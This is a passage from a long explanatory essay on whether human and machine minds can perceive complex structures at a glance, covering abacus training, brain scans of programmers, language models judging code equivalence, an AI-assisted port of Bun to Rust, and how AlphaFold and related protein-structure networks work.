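In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh reported that as people improved, they made more moves that they later undid. But Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, thought those players were still fairly weak. Their own study covered 173 games by 59 people, including some extremely good players from two tournaments. By the two loosest of their five definitions of extra moves, these became more common as beginners improved and then less common. By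 all five, the best players made few.

We can't tell from log files why someone moved a piece back and forth, and some of these moves were probably slips or changes of plan. But the pattern makes sense if players use the screen while their own judgment is slow and rely on it less as they learn to recognize where a piece fits. In that case, using the screen would help players develop the faculty they later use instead.

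Mental abacus users make this transition deliberately. On a Japanese abacus, each column shows one digit, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one. Students first learn to calculate on a real abacus, then picture one and move the imaginary beads. Visual working memory holds only a few items, so it was unclear how anyone could picture so many beads. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012) reports experiments with children in India which suggest that mental abacus users chunk the beads by column, a pattern taken from the physical tool, and store each column separately.

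It is less clear that the training increases capacity itself. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) found that 90 children who took abacus lessons improved on a measure of visual and spatial memory, compared with 100 who didn't. But the researchers didn't assign the children to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

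### Are human minds already universal?

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejects the fear that AI could become so much better at thinking that we would be like insects to it. His argument is short:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
3. Human brains are universal computers.
4. So people can think anything that an AI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and technology can remove those limits.

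The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. David Deutsch replies with a dilemma in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. If we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something else, then we could never explain some parts of the world, a claim he considers little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

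The second step is a solid result about computers with unlimited time and memory. The fact that no brain has unlimited memory is a weak objection, because a person can always fetch more paper. But we can infer almost nothing about how a mind works from its universality. Alan Turing's original model of a universal computer looks at one square of a paper tape at a time, so a mind that could see only one symbol at a time would be as universal as one that saw a million, provided it could write things down. Two universal minds can compute the same things and still differ enormously in what they notice quickly, as Ann does before and after somebody draws the magic square.

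Suppose a program fails only when three particular facts about it hold together, and there are 1,000 facts to consider. These form about 166 million combinations of three. A person checking one combination per second without a break would need more than five years. A computer could check them much faster, but only if its user knew what sort of combination to look for. A mind with all 1,000 facts available at once might notice the combination that causes the failure without having planned a search.

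But once somebody points out the three facts, an ordinary programmer can probably see the problem in a minute. Examples like this are the strongest support for Deutsch's argument. People can often understand a discovery that they would never have made, because a good explanation leaves out nearly everything that the search had to consider. His argument is weaker for results with no short explanation, because a reader can store a long one on paper but still has to take it in a few chunks at a time.

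A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. A small language model with seven billion parameters does roughly 14 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one operation per second on paper would need more than 440 years, and might still have no idea why the resulting word was the right one. One participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* makes a similar point with the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese. If anything there understands Chinese, it is the man and the rules together, not the man alone.

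Another participant objects that Deutsch means the ability to create explanations, which is more than computation. If so, the theorem about computers no longer proves his conclusion. He also needs the claim that people can create every possible explanation, which is hard to test because we can't list the explanations we can't think of.

Deutsch gives another answer in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*. If some thought required special hardware, that hardware would still be a kind of computer, so engineers could build a device that exchanged the same signals with the rest of the brain. This is a good reason to doubt that any mind must remain superior to us forever. But the device would remove the disadvantage by giving people the missing module, so the argument doesn't show that they could have managed just as well without one.

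### Seeing the weather

In a passage cut from *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, a draft of his 2012 paper, Sotala used a weather simulation to illustrate what such a module might add. He noted that people can study only a small part of the simulation at a time, which makes subtle errors hard to spot. A mind that contained the simulation might notice its relevant details as quickly as we notice those of a picture.

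A grid with points every quarter of a degree has about a million points at each height. With 20 heights and five quantities, such as temperature and wind speed, the simulation produces about 100 million numbers for each moment. A person reading three numbers per second would need a year to read them all.

Forecasters use maps instead, which work well because people quickly spot a swirl or a sharp boundary. But one map usually shows only a few quantities at one height. To relate two maps, the forecaster has to remember the first while looking at the second, or look back at it.

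The connection from a person to a tool is also narrow. A fast typist manages perhaps 80 words a minute. By comparison, about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and the signals they carry don't have to be put into words. A built-in simulation could have a similar connection to the rest of the mind.

To perceive a weather simulation, a mind would need more than extra bandwidth. As with any new sense, it would also need a way to recognize storms in the numbers. Even if it perceived the simulation perfectly, it would have to compare it with real measurements to learn where the simulation was wrong about the weather.

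### AI assistants

Unlike a map, an AI assistant can look for features nobody specified in advance and describe them in ordinary language. A programmer can ask it what a program does or where it might fail. The programmer may come to understand the program better, or may just get a working program sooner.

In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics exercises. Students with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the exercises than students with only their books and notes, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher than the book group on the exercises and about the same on the exam.

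Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar with programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and gave some of them an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and they didn't finish the tasks reliably faster. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning to begin with.

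Greg Kestin and colleagues got a much better result with an AI tutor designed to teach the material one step at a time. In their 2025 experiment, 194 physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much from the tutor as from a class with plenty of active participation, and in less time.

All three experiments used systems weaker than the best ones today and material that people can also learn without AI, so they don't show whether an assistant can help people understand things that would otherwise be beyond them. Claude's result about the six-dimensional sphere is closer to such a case, but the geometer who came to accept it had to do the computations himself.

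## Do programmers or language models perceive code?

Programmers seem to understand code mostly by reasoning, using brain areas that also serve logic and other demanding tasks. Language models have something closer to perception. They process a whole program at once, and can often tell without written reasoning whether a small edit changes what the program does. But they do much better when they work through the code step by step, and their most impressive practical results depend on running the code and fixing what fails.

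### Programmers in the scanner

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned the brains of 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a picture-based language for young children. Participants read either a short program or a description of the same procedure in ordinary sentences, and predicted the result. Comparing the two separates reading code from mentally carrying out the procedure it describes.

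Code strongly activated a network at the front and top of the brain that is active in many difficult tasks. It activated this network more than the sentences did, although people generally took longer over the sentences. Language areas responded much less to code than to sentences. Every area outside the visual cortex that responded to code also responded when people memorized the positions of squares, so there was no sign of an area specialized for code.

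Half of the Python problems had Japanese variable names. The language areas of the 18 participants who knew no Japanese responded to these names just as they did to English ones. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that people didn't think much about what the names meant, because they didn't need the meanings to find the answer.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned 15 programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. The programmers read short functions and judged whether a given output was right. For comparison, they also memorized functions with the words and symbols scrambled. Real code activated areas mainly on the left side of the brain, which overlapped most with the areas the same people used for formal logic. The researchers could tell "for" loops from "if" conditions by the patterns of activity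 there 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A later study, *Learning to program “recycles” preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms* (2025), scanned 22 students before and after their first Python course. In the first scan, they read descriptions of loops and conditions in plain English. The same reasoning network was active, and its activity patterns already distinguished loops from conditions. After the course, its patterns also distinguished them in Python, and the old and new patterns shared information. The students had apparently learned a new notation for procedures that their brains could already represent.

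If reading code depends on general reasoning areas, those areas must also handle everything else a programmer is thinking about. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a programmer without a codic cortex. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because predicting a program's output usually requires reasoning. None of these experiments tested whether people could describe the gist of a program after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Specialization might also take many years, or involve groups of neurons too small for a scanner to detect. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* cites a study by Ikutani and colleagues that found finely tuned representations of source code in the brain.

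There is some evidence that programmers get the gist of code before they reason through it. Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Language as “assistive technology” for programming*, scanned the brains of 30 students who had taken one Python course. Activity peaked earlier in the language network than in the reasoning network. In two regions linked to language, the activity patterns that distinguished loops from conditionals in Python also distinguished them in plain English. Liu and Bedny propose that the language network provides an early, abstract gist, which the reasoning network then works out in detail. The timing is uncertain, because the scanner measured blood flow, which can rise at different speeds in different areas. Recognizing a loop also requires much less than understanding what the program computes.

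### How a language model reads a program

A language model receives a program as tokens, short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and symbols. The line `a, b = b, a + b` from the iterative Fibonacci program might become nine tokens, one for each letter, comma and operator. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can add information from earlier tokens to a token's list. By the last layer, the list for the plus sign may reflect what a and b hold as well as the sign itself.

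This single pass is the closest thing a language model has to a glance. The layers process all the program's tokens in parallel, and the number of layers is the same for hard and easy programs. When the model reasons in writing, it makes another pass for every token it writes and can use everything it has already written, much as a person does when working on paper.

Researchers train probes on a model's internal numbers to find out what it represents during a pass. Suppose a program sets x to 3, then y to x + 4, then x to y − 2. At the end x is 5, a number that doesn't appear in the program. To train a probe for x, researchers record the model's internal numbers at that point for thousands of such programs and look for a weighted sum of them that gives the value of x. If the same weights work on new programs, the model's internal state contains the value in an accessible form.

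In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a language model only to predict the next token in programs for navigating a grid. The training data included examples of the grid before and after each program, but never the states in between. A probe could recover those states from the model's internal activations, and became more accurate as the model's training went on. Jin and Rinard also used a control to check that the probe wasn't computing the states itself.

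More recently, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reported that simple probes find representations of programs inside models that work as coding agents.

It is harder to show that a model uses the information a probe finds. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may recover an answer that the model's own remaining layers can't. A stronger test would be to change the model's internal numbers to represent x as 6 and see whether its answer changes to match.

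*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that language models don't simulate programs. On this view, they have learned which values tend to follow which code, and they lose track of a program's state when the code departs from familiar patterns. But statistical learning can still produce a representation, just as a chess master learns chunks from thousands of games. The important question is how well the representation works on unfamiliar code.

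### Same program, different text

Yudkowsky wanted a codic cortex to recognize that a recursive and an iterative Fibonacci program do the same thing. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, and the models had to judge whether the two programs in each pair always produced the same output. One of the paper's examples is a pair of Fibonacci programs like these. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 78% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

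The easiest pairs of programs differed only in the names of variables, and the best score on these was 91.5%. On pairs that used different algorithms, o3-mini got 84%. It did worst on programs for graphics chips that a compiler had extensively rearranged, where it correctly identified only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the pairs that did different things. So it tended to classify programs that looked very different as behaving differently.

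Llama 3.1's scores rose modestly with model size, from 55% at 8 billion parameters to 60% at 70 billion and 64% at 405 billion. These models are now well out of date, and newer ones do much better on simple tests.

Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, came closest to separating recognition at a glance from reasoning. They made one to five edits to each of 418 short Python programs. Some edits were harmless, such as renaming a variable or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. Others changed what the program did, for example by swapping plus and minus signs. No program had more than one harmful edit. The model had to say whether the edited program was equivalent to the original and, if it wasn't, which type of edit was responsible.

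The table gives the scores of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Task | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different, one edit | 98.3% | 100% |
| Same or different, five edits | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Which edit did it, one edit | 93.8% | 100% |
| Which edit did it, five edits | 18.2% | 91.3% |

When there is only one edit, the model can find the harmful edit by comparing the two texts. When there are five, it has to disregard four harmless ones, and without step-by-step reasoning it did worse than random guessing among the four types of harmful edit. It still judged 79% of these pairs correctly as the same or different. It often detected that something was wrong without identifying what, a little like a radiologist who has seen a mammogram for half a second.

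*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used solutions that people had submitted to programming contests in C++, Java and Python, which vary more than edited copies do. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, recognized 80% to 84% of equivalent pairs in the same language and 81% to 85% of those in different languages. Changing the language made almost no difference, which is good evidence that the model works with something more abstract than the text.

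The model also judged more non-equivalent pairs equivalent when the programs had a similar structure. When Sun and colleagues asked it about 900 pairs three times each, its answers were inconsistent for 18% of them. It correctly identified 83% of equivalent pairs on the easiest problems and 54% on the hardest. It wrongly called 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs equivalent on the easiest problems and 33% on the hardest.

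Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also tested on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly got wrong. All three models failed on 24 of these. This is a poor measure of the newer models' overall accuracy, because the pairs were all ones o4-mini had failed on, and some of the reference answers were wrong.

### Learning from running programs

Predicting a program's output for one input is a narrower task than judging equivalence, because the model has to follow only one run, though that run may be long. Suppose we start the iterative Fibonacci program from 7 and 4 instead of 0 and 1, with n = 30. A model can go through the loop 30 times, writing down both values each time, or it can recognize the Fibonacci rule and use the 29th and 30th Fibonacci numbers, which it may have memorized: 7 × 514,229 + 4 × 832,040 = 6,927,763. A single pass through the model has a fixed number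 of layers, so it can't follow a loop for an unlimited number of rounds without a shortcut like this.

Ordinary training text contains plenty of code but much less about what happens inside a program as it runs. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, added this information. Their Code World Model has 32 billion parameters, and part of its training data came from a Python interpreter, the software that runs Python programs. A record of a running program is called a trace. For the iterative program with n = 3, a trace might look like this:

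```
line                  a   b
a, b = 0, 1           0   1
a, b = b, a + b       1   1
a, b = b, a + b       1   2
a, b = b, a + b       2   3
return a              2
```

Yudkowsky's suggestion of running each line on many inputs would give a codic cortex the same sort of data. The model can simulate Python programs step by step, and the team reports early signs that this helps its reasoning. But writing out each state is closer to working on paper than to seeing what a program does. Researchers could test whether traces also help a model understand code at a glance by training two otherwise identical models, one with traces and one without, and comparing them without written reasoning.

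### Half a million lines in eleven days

Language models can now do very large programming jobs despite their uneven performance on these tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 and finished in 11 days.

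He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Up to 64 instances of Claude then worked at once. For each file, one instance wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. None of the code worked at first. Fixing one structural problem revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the instances divided up. They then worked through Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

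The finished version passed every test, and the developer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on his computer.

Much of this success came from the number of instances and the feedback they received. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, or roughly 700 working days in total. Sixty-four instances over 11 days also comes to about 700 days, though the instances worked around the clock. By this rough measure, each instance did about as much in a day as an engineer would have. That is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to superiority in kind. Translating a program file by file also requires little ability to see the whole program at once.

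Still, some of the work depended on reading. The reviewing instances saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and found serious mistakes that the compiler had accepted. In one case, the program released memory while another component was still using it.

The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. For example, one line checked that an operation gave the expected result. In Zig, the operation runs in every version of the program, but in Rust, the released version leaves out the whole check, including the operation inside it, so a feature that worked for the developers could fail for users. Anyone who knows both languages well could explain this difference, but the instances that wrote and reviewed the line didn't notice it. A codic cortex is supposed to be good at noticing such differences.

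### A codic cortex nobody designed?

Language models have acquired part of a codic cortex by learning to predict text. A model can predict the next token of a program more easily if it tracks the values of the variables, so training favours internal representations of those values, although no engineer specifies which features to extract. These models process a program's tokens in parallel, handle programs they have never seen and can use the features they extract when they write or repair code.

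Language models are weakest on invariance and on the load a program places on them. Qwen3-235B could pick out a single edit at a glance but lost track of the important one when there were several. In terms of Yudkowsky's layers, this suggests that, at a glance, models recognize local features, such as a changed sign, better than what a whole program computes. However, the best comparison of glances with reasoning covers only one model and very short programs, and the strongest models of late 2026 may see considerably more.

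Perception still matters when a model reasons step by step, because each written step depends on further passes in which the model has to pick out the right line or value. Chess masters combine perception and search in a similar way. A model that perceived more in a single pass would probably need fewer written steps, and might notice a problem like the missing operation in Bun without being told to look.

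## Do protein-structure networks have an intuition for molecules?

Protein-structure networks have something close to an intuition for how proteins fold. Within minutes they predict shapes that nobody can work out by hand, including many unlike the examples they learned from. They are less reliable at predicting how drugs attach to proteins, and depend more on having seen similar examples in their training data. Most also can't reason about their own predictions, so several groups are trying to combine them with language models.

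### A chain that folds itself

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. A chain of a few hundred residues usually folds into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the order of the residues from DNA is now cheap. But John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold at Google DeepMind, says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that finding the shape by experiment takes about a year and $100,000 per protein.

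In principle, a computer could find a protein's shape from physics, because a protein tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (Roney and Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes two obstacles. It is hard to write an energy formula that is both accurate and quick to calculate, and even with a perfect formula, the computer would still have to search for the lowest-energy shape. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a trillion shapes per second would need more than 10^28 years to check them all.

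Human vision doesn't help much with predicting protein structures either. Jumper says that people are bad at it, and that he saw no reason why a network designed for images should be the right one for the problem.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and looks up the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. These contain clues about which of the protein's amino acids touch when it folds. In the invented example below, which has four species, each letter stands for a kind of amino acid.

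```
position     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
species 1    M  A  K  L  G  V  S  E
species 2    M  A  E  L  G  I  S  K
species 3    M  S  K  L  G  V  S  E
species 4    M  A  E  L  G  V  T  K
```

Positions 3 and 8 change together. K carries a positive charge and E a negative one, so the two positions always have opposite charges, which attract. This suggests that the positions are next to each other in the folded protein. If one mutates, the contact breaks unless the other changes too. Four species could show this pattern by chance, so AlphaFold 2 needs more sequences. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy falls substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences and improves little beyond 100.

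The network collects this evidence in a table with an entry for every pair of residues. For a protein of 300 residues, the table has 90,000 entries, each a list of numbers describing how two residues relate. The network passes information back and forth between the table and the related sequences over 48 blocks of layers.

The entries have to fit together, because not every set of distances is possible in a real object. Suppose residues A and B are 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and B and C are 5 apart. A and C must then be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart (6 − 5 and 6 + 5). If the related sequences leave it unclear whether A and C are 8 or 14 ångströms apart, that range rules out 14.

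AlphaFold 2 has "triangle updates", which revise the entry for one side of a triangle of residues using the entries for the other two. Its designers chose which entries to combine, and the network learned how to combine them. Anyone can check one triangle, but 300 residues form 4,455,100 triangles, and changing one distance affects 298 of them.

The next part of the network turns the table into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and a direction, and starts with all the pieces in the same place. Each piece then moves according to the table and to where the other pieces are relative to it. The pieces can move independently, even though the real chain is connected. Jumper compares keeping the chain connected to working with a robot arm with 900 joints, in which every small adjustment would swing everything further along.

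Finally, the network feeds its answer back in and repeats the process. Jumper and colleagues trained extra networks to read out the developing structure after every block, which gave 192 snapshots over four passes. For the protein LmrP, the network had the right structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the COVID-19 virus, it rearranged the parts several times and needed nearly all its layers. The process looks like a glance for LmrP and more like a search for ORF8, though neither involves written reasoning.

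The crucial test came in 2020 at CASP14, a round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within the width of an atom. Predicting the structure of a 384-residue protein took about a minute on one graphics processor.

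### Turning the molecule

A molecule doesn't change when you rotate it, but the coordinates of its atoms do. A network is equivariant if its output rotates along with its input. Suppose an equivariant network receives an atom at (1, 0) and places a second atom at (2, 0). If you rotate the input 90 degrees anticlockwise, the first atom moves to (0, 1), and the network will place the second at (0, 2). The distance between the atoms is 1 either way, so it is an invariant.

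The part of AlphaFold 2 that moves the residues is equivariant by design. A molecule and its mirror image have the same distances between atoms, so distances alone can't distinguish them. AlphaFold 2 learned the difference mainly from its training penalty, which measures errors in the atoms' positions in each residue's frame of reference.

Jumper disagrees with the many researchers who credited AlphaFold 2's success to equivariance. AlphaFold 2 beat its predecessor by about 30 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, and removing the equivariant component lowered its score by only two or two and a half points. But removing both this component and the repeated passes made accuracy collapse. He thinks the system solved many of its problems in two ways, so removing one usually did little harm.

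AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), replaces the equivariant component with a diffusion model, a kind of network also common in image generation. During training, this model receives true atomic positions with random errors added and learns to recover the originals. It learns how neighbouring atoms fit together from correcting small errors, and the overall arrangement from correcting large ones. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and corrects them over many steps. The training examples appear in random orientations, so the model learns from them that orientation doesn't matter.

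The change made it easier to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which don't consist of amino acids. But it also led the model to sometimes predict neat structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by also training the model on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold system, which draws such stretches as long loose loops. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs and most of the machinery that processes it. Jumper thinks this earlier part of the network largely determines the structure and the diffusion model fills in details.

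*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) went much further. Its network, developed at Apple, has no table of pairs, no triangle updates and no list of related sequences. It uses ordinary transformer layers, like those in language models, and trains on randomly rotated proteins. The table below gives average scores on two sets of proteins, where 1 means a perfect match with the true structure.

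| Network | Pair table | Related sequences | 183 easier proteins | 70 CASP14 proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | yes | yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | yes | no | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | no | no | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | no | no | 0.837 | 0.720 |

The fairest comparison is with ESMFold, which also works without related sequences. The larger SimpleFold did slightly worse than ESMFold on the easier proteins and slightly better on the hard ones. So a network doesn't need built-in triangles to predict structures well. But nearly all of the roughly nine million structures that SimpleFold trained on were themselves predictions by AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, so it may have learned much of its geometry from networks that had the triangles. If so, its results are weaker evidence that designers don't have to build such structure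 in.

### The strongest systems of 2026

Progress since AlphaFold 3 has been fastest on molecules that bind to each other. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE. It more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark, where the drugs and binding sites are very unlike those in the training data. It also made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 on unfamiliar pairs of antibodies and their targets.

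*10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (新智元, 2026) describes how a 15-person start-up, Geodesic Intelligence, overtook IsoDDE on another benchmark, FoldBench, in November with its model NovaAtom-Lite. The same month, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took several first places at CASP17 in Rome, including for single proteins and for complexes of antibodies with their targets. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) explains that the team's EnsembleFold runs several prediction engines in parallel, scores the candidate structures and picks the best.

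Other systems also improve with repeated attempts. Abramson and colleagues got their best antibody results by running AlphaFold 3 from 1,000 random starting points instead of the usual five. Whatever intuition these networks have, their best results often come from many attempts.

### What have the networks learned?

Roney and Ovchinnikov tested whether AlphaFold 2 can judge a structure without help from related sequences. They took 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures ranging from good to bad, and gave AlphaFold one sequence and one candidate at a time. They scored each candidate by AlphaFold's confidence and by how closely its predicted structure matched the candidate.

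These scores ranked the candidates almost correctly, with an average rank correlation with true quality of 0.925, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. DeepAccNet, a network built for this purpose, reached 0.831, and the hand-written energy formula in the Rosetta software reached 0.760. But when AlphaFold received neither related sequences nor a candidate, its predictions were poor, averaging 0.408 on the scale in the table above.

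So AlphaFold could recognize a good structure that it couldn't find, much as someone may recognize a crossword answer they couldn't think of. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function, a score that is best near the protein's natural shape, and uses the related sequences to get close to that shape. To test this, they used the score to guide a wider search, which considerably improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

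The learned score probably differs from the real physics, though. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* reports that AlphaFold accurately predicts which proteins bind to the protein LC8, and that its scores track measured binding strength. But the paper concludes that the learned function is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near the lowest energies. Such a network could tell a good fold from a slightly worse one without having learned how a protein folds.

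*Two Stages of Folding* (2026) looks inside ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, and finds that all three first spread chemical information, such as charge, into the table of pairs and later work out the geometry. A simple probe can read the distance between two residues from the table with high accuracy. When the researchers changed the numbers that represent charge or distance, the predicted chain bent back on itself in a hairpin, so the network uses these numbers.

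According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, first learned a one-dimensional representation of protein structure during training.

*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks down ESMFold's internal activity into a large dictionary of features, each active only some of the time. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers checked the labels on data it hadn't seen. The features for individual residues mostly carried over what a protein language model had already learned about them, while ESMFold computed the geometry in its table of residue pairs.

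A protein language model learns by predicting amino acids in sequences, as an ordinary language model learns by predicting words. Biohub (2026) trained one called ESMC on about 2.8 billion sequences, and found features in it that correspond to principles of structure and function. ESMC was not trained on protein shapes, but a second network, ESMFold2, can turn its representations into atomic positions. ESMFold2 predicts how antibodies bind their targets more successfully than AlphaFold 3, even when AlphaFold 3 is given related sequences and ESMFold2 is not.

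### Two folds and blocked pockets

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in the database of experimental results. Its prediction is a poor guide when a protein has more than one structure. Part of the bacterial protein RfaH, for example, can change from a bundle of spirals into a barrel of flat strands.

Wang and colleagues tested SimpleFold on proteins with two known structures by generating several predictions for each protein and scoring how well they covered both structures. The largest SimpleFold scored 0.893 on proteins that change shape when another molecule binds, but 0.734 on proteins that switch folds. It was also bad at predicting which parts of the fold-switching proteins move. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the true movements, about the same as for the version with one-thirtieth as many parameters, although the larger model predicted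 the overall shapes better.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered proteins in ways that should change how a molecule such as a drug attaches. In one test, they took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids lining the binding pocket with tiny ones, which removed most of the attraction, or with bulky ones, which left no room for ATP. AlphaFold 3 and similar networks still tended to place ATP in the pocket.

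The networks' error is partly understandable, because they have to put the ligand somewhere, they are trained on molecules that do bind, and the rest of the altered sequence still looks like an enzyme that binds ATP. But a chemist who saw the blocked pocket would look for another place for ATP or say that it no longer fits. The networks seem to have relied more on the protein's resemblance to familiar ones than on whether there was room for ATP.

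*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5% of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position on a standard benchmark, and 93.2% when it was given the binding pocket. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that such networks' accuracy depends strongly on how similar a case is to their training data. They sometimes fail to produce the right position at all, and sometimes produce it but rank another one higher.

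### Intuition or pattern-matching?

AlphaFold, like an expert's intuition, is fast, accurate and hard to put into words. It gives coordinates and an estimate of its own accuracy, but no reasons. Jumper distinguishes prediction from understanding, by which he means having a small set of facts that one person can pass on to another, perhaps on an index card. He thinks AlphaFold predicts, but people still have to derive the understanding themselves. Researchers have no instruction sheet for protein folding like the one for sexing chicks.

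The blocked pockets support the view that these networks match patterns near their training data, but much human perception can fairly be described the same way. Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random, and people are bad at recognizing upside-down faces. It is more useful to ask how far beyond the training data the patterns still apply.

Protein-structure networks generalize quite well to unfamiliar single proteins. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 newer protein chains, none of which closely resembled a protein in its training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, higher than at CASP14 but still about the width of an atom.

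Jumper describes a case that shows how useful this can be. Biologists were studying midnolin, a little-known protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins. They ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of about 500 proteins that it seemed to affect. In roughly 40% of the predictions, midnolin clamped onto a piece of the other protein. When the biologists removed that piece from about ten of these proteins, midnolin no longer disposed of nine of them. Disposal of the last one only slowed, but AlphaFold had predicted two clamping points on it, and removing both stopped disposal completely.

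Designed proteins are a harder test, because evolution has never produced them. Biohub used ESMFold2 to design small proteins to attach to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In the laboratory, 36% to 88% of the compact designs attached to their target, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of the designs based on antibodies. The successful designs had little similarity to any sequence in public databases.

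Drug molecules have no evolutionary relatives to provide clues, and experimenters have examined only a tiny share of the possible ones, so it makes sense that networks generalize less well to them. Imperfect models can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches in which AlphaFold 2's predicted structures led to about as many new drug-like molecules as experimental structures did, and the molecules were about as good.

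"Intuition" therefore seems a fair word for what the networks have about folding, as long as it doesn't imply that they understand physics. Their intuition about drugs is more like that of a specialist who has seen too few cases.

### Connecting a network to a mind

AlphaFold can't use its own predictions to explain a disease or plan an experiment, so on Yudkowsky's definition it isn't a sensory modality. 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026) quotes Jumper asking how to make a superhuman structure predictor work with a machine that can read science and reason about it a little. In June 2026 Jumper moved to Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude.

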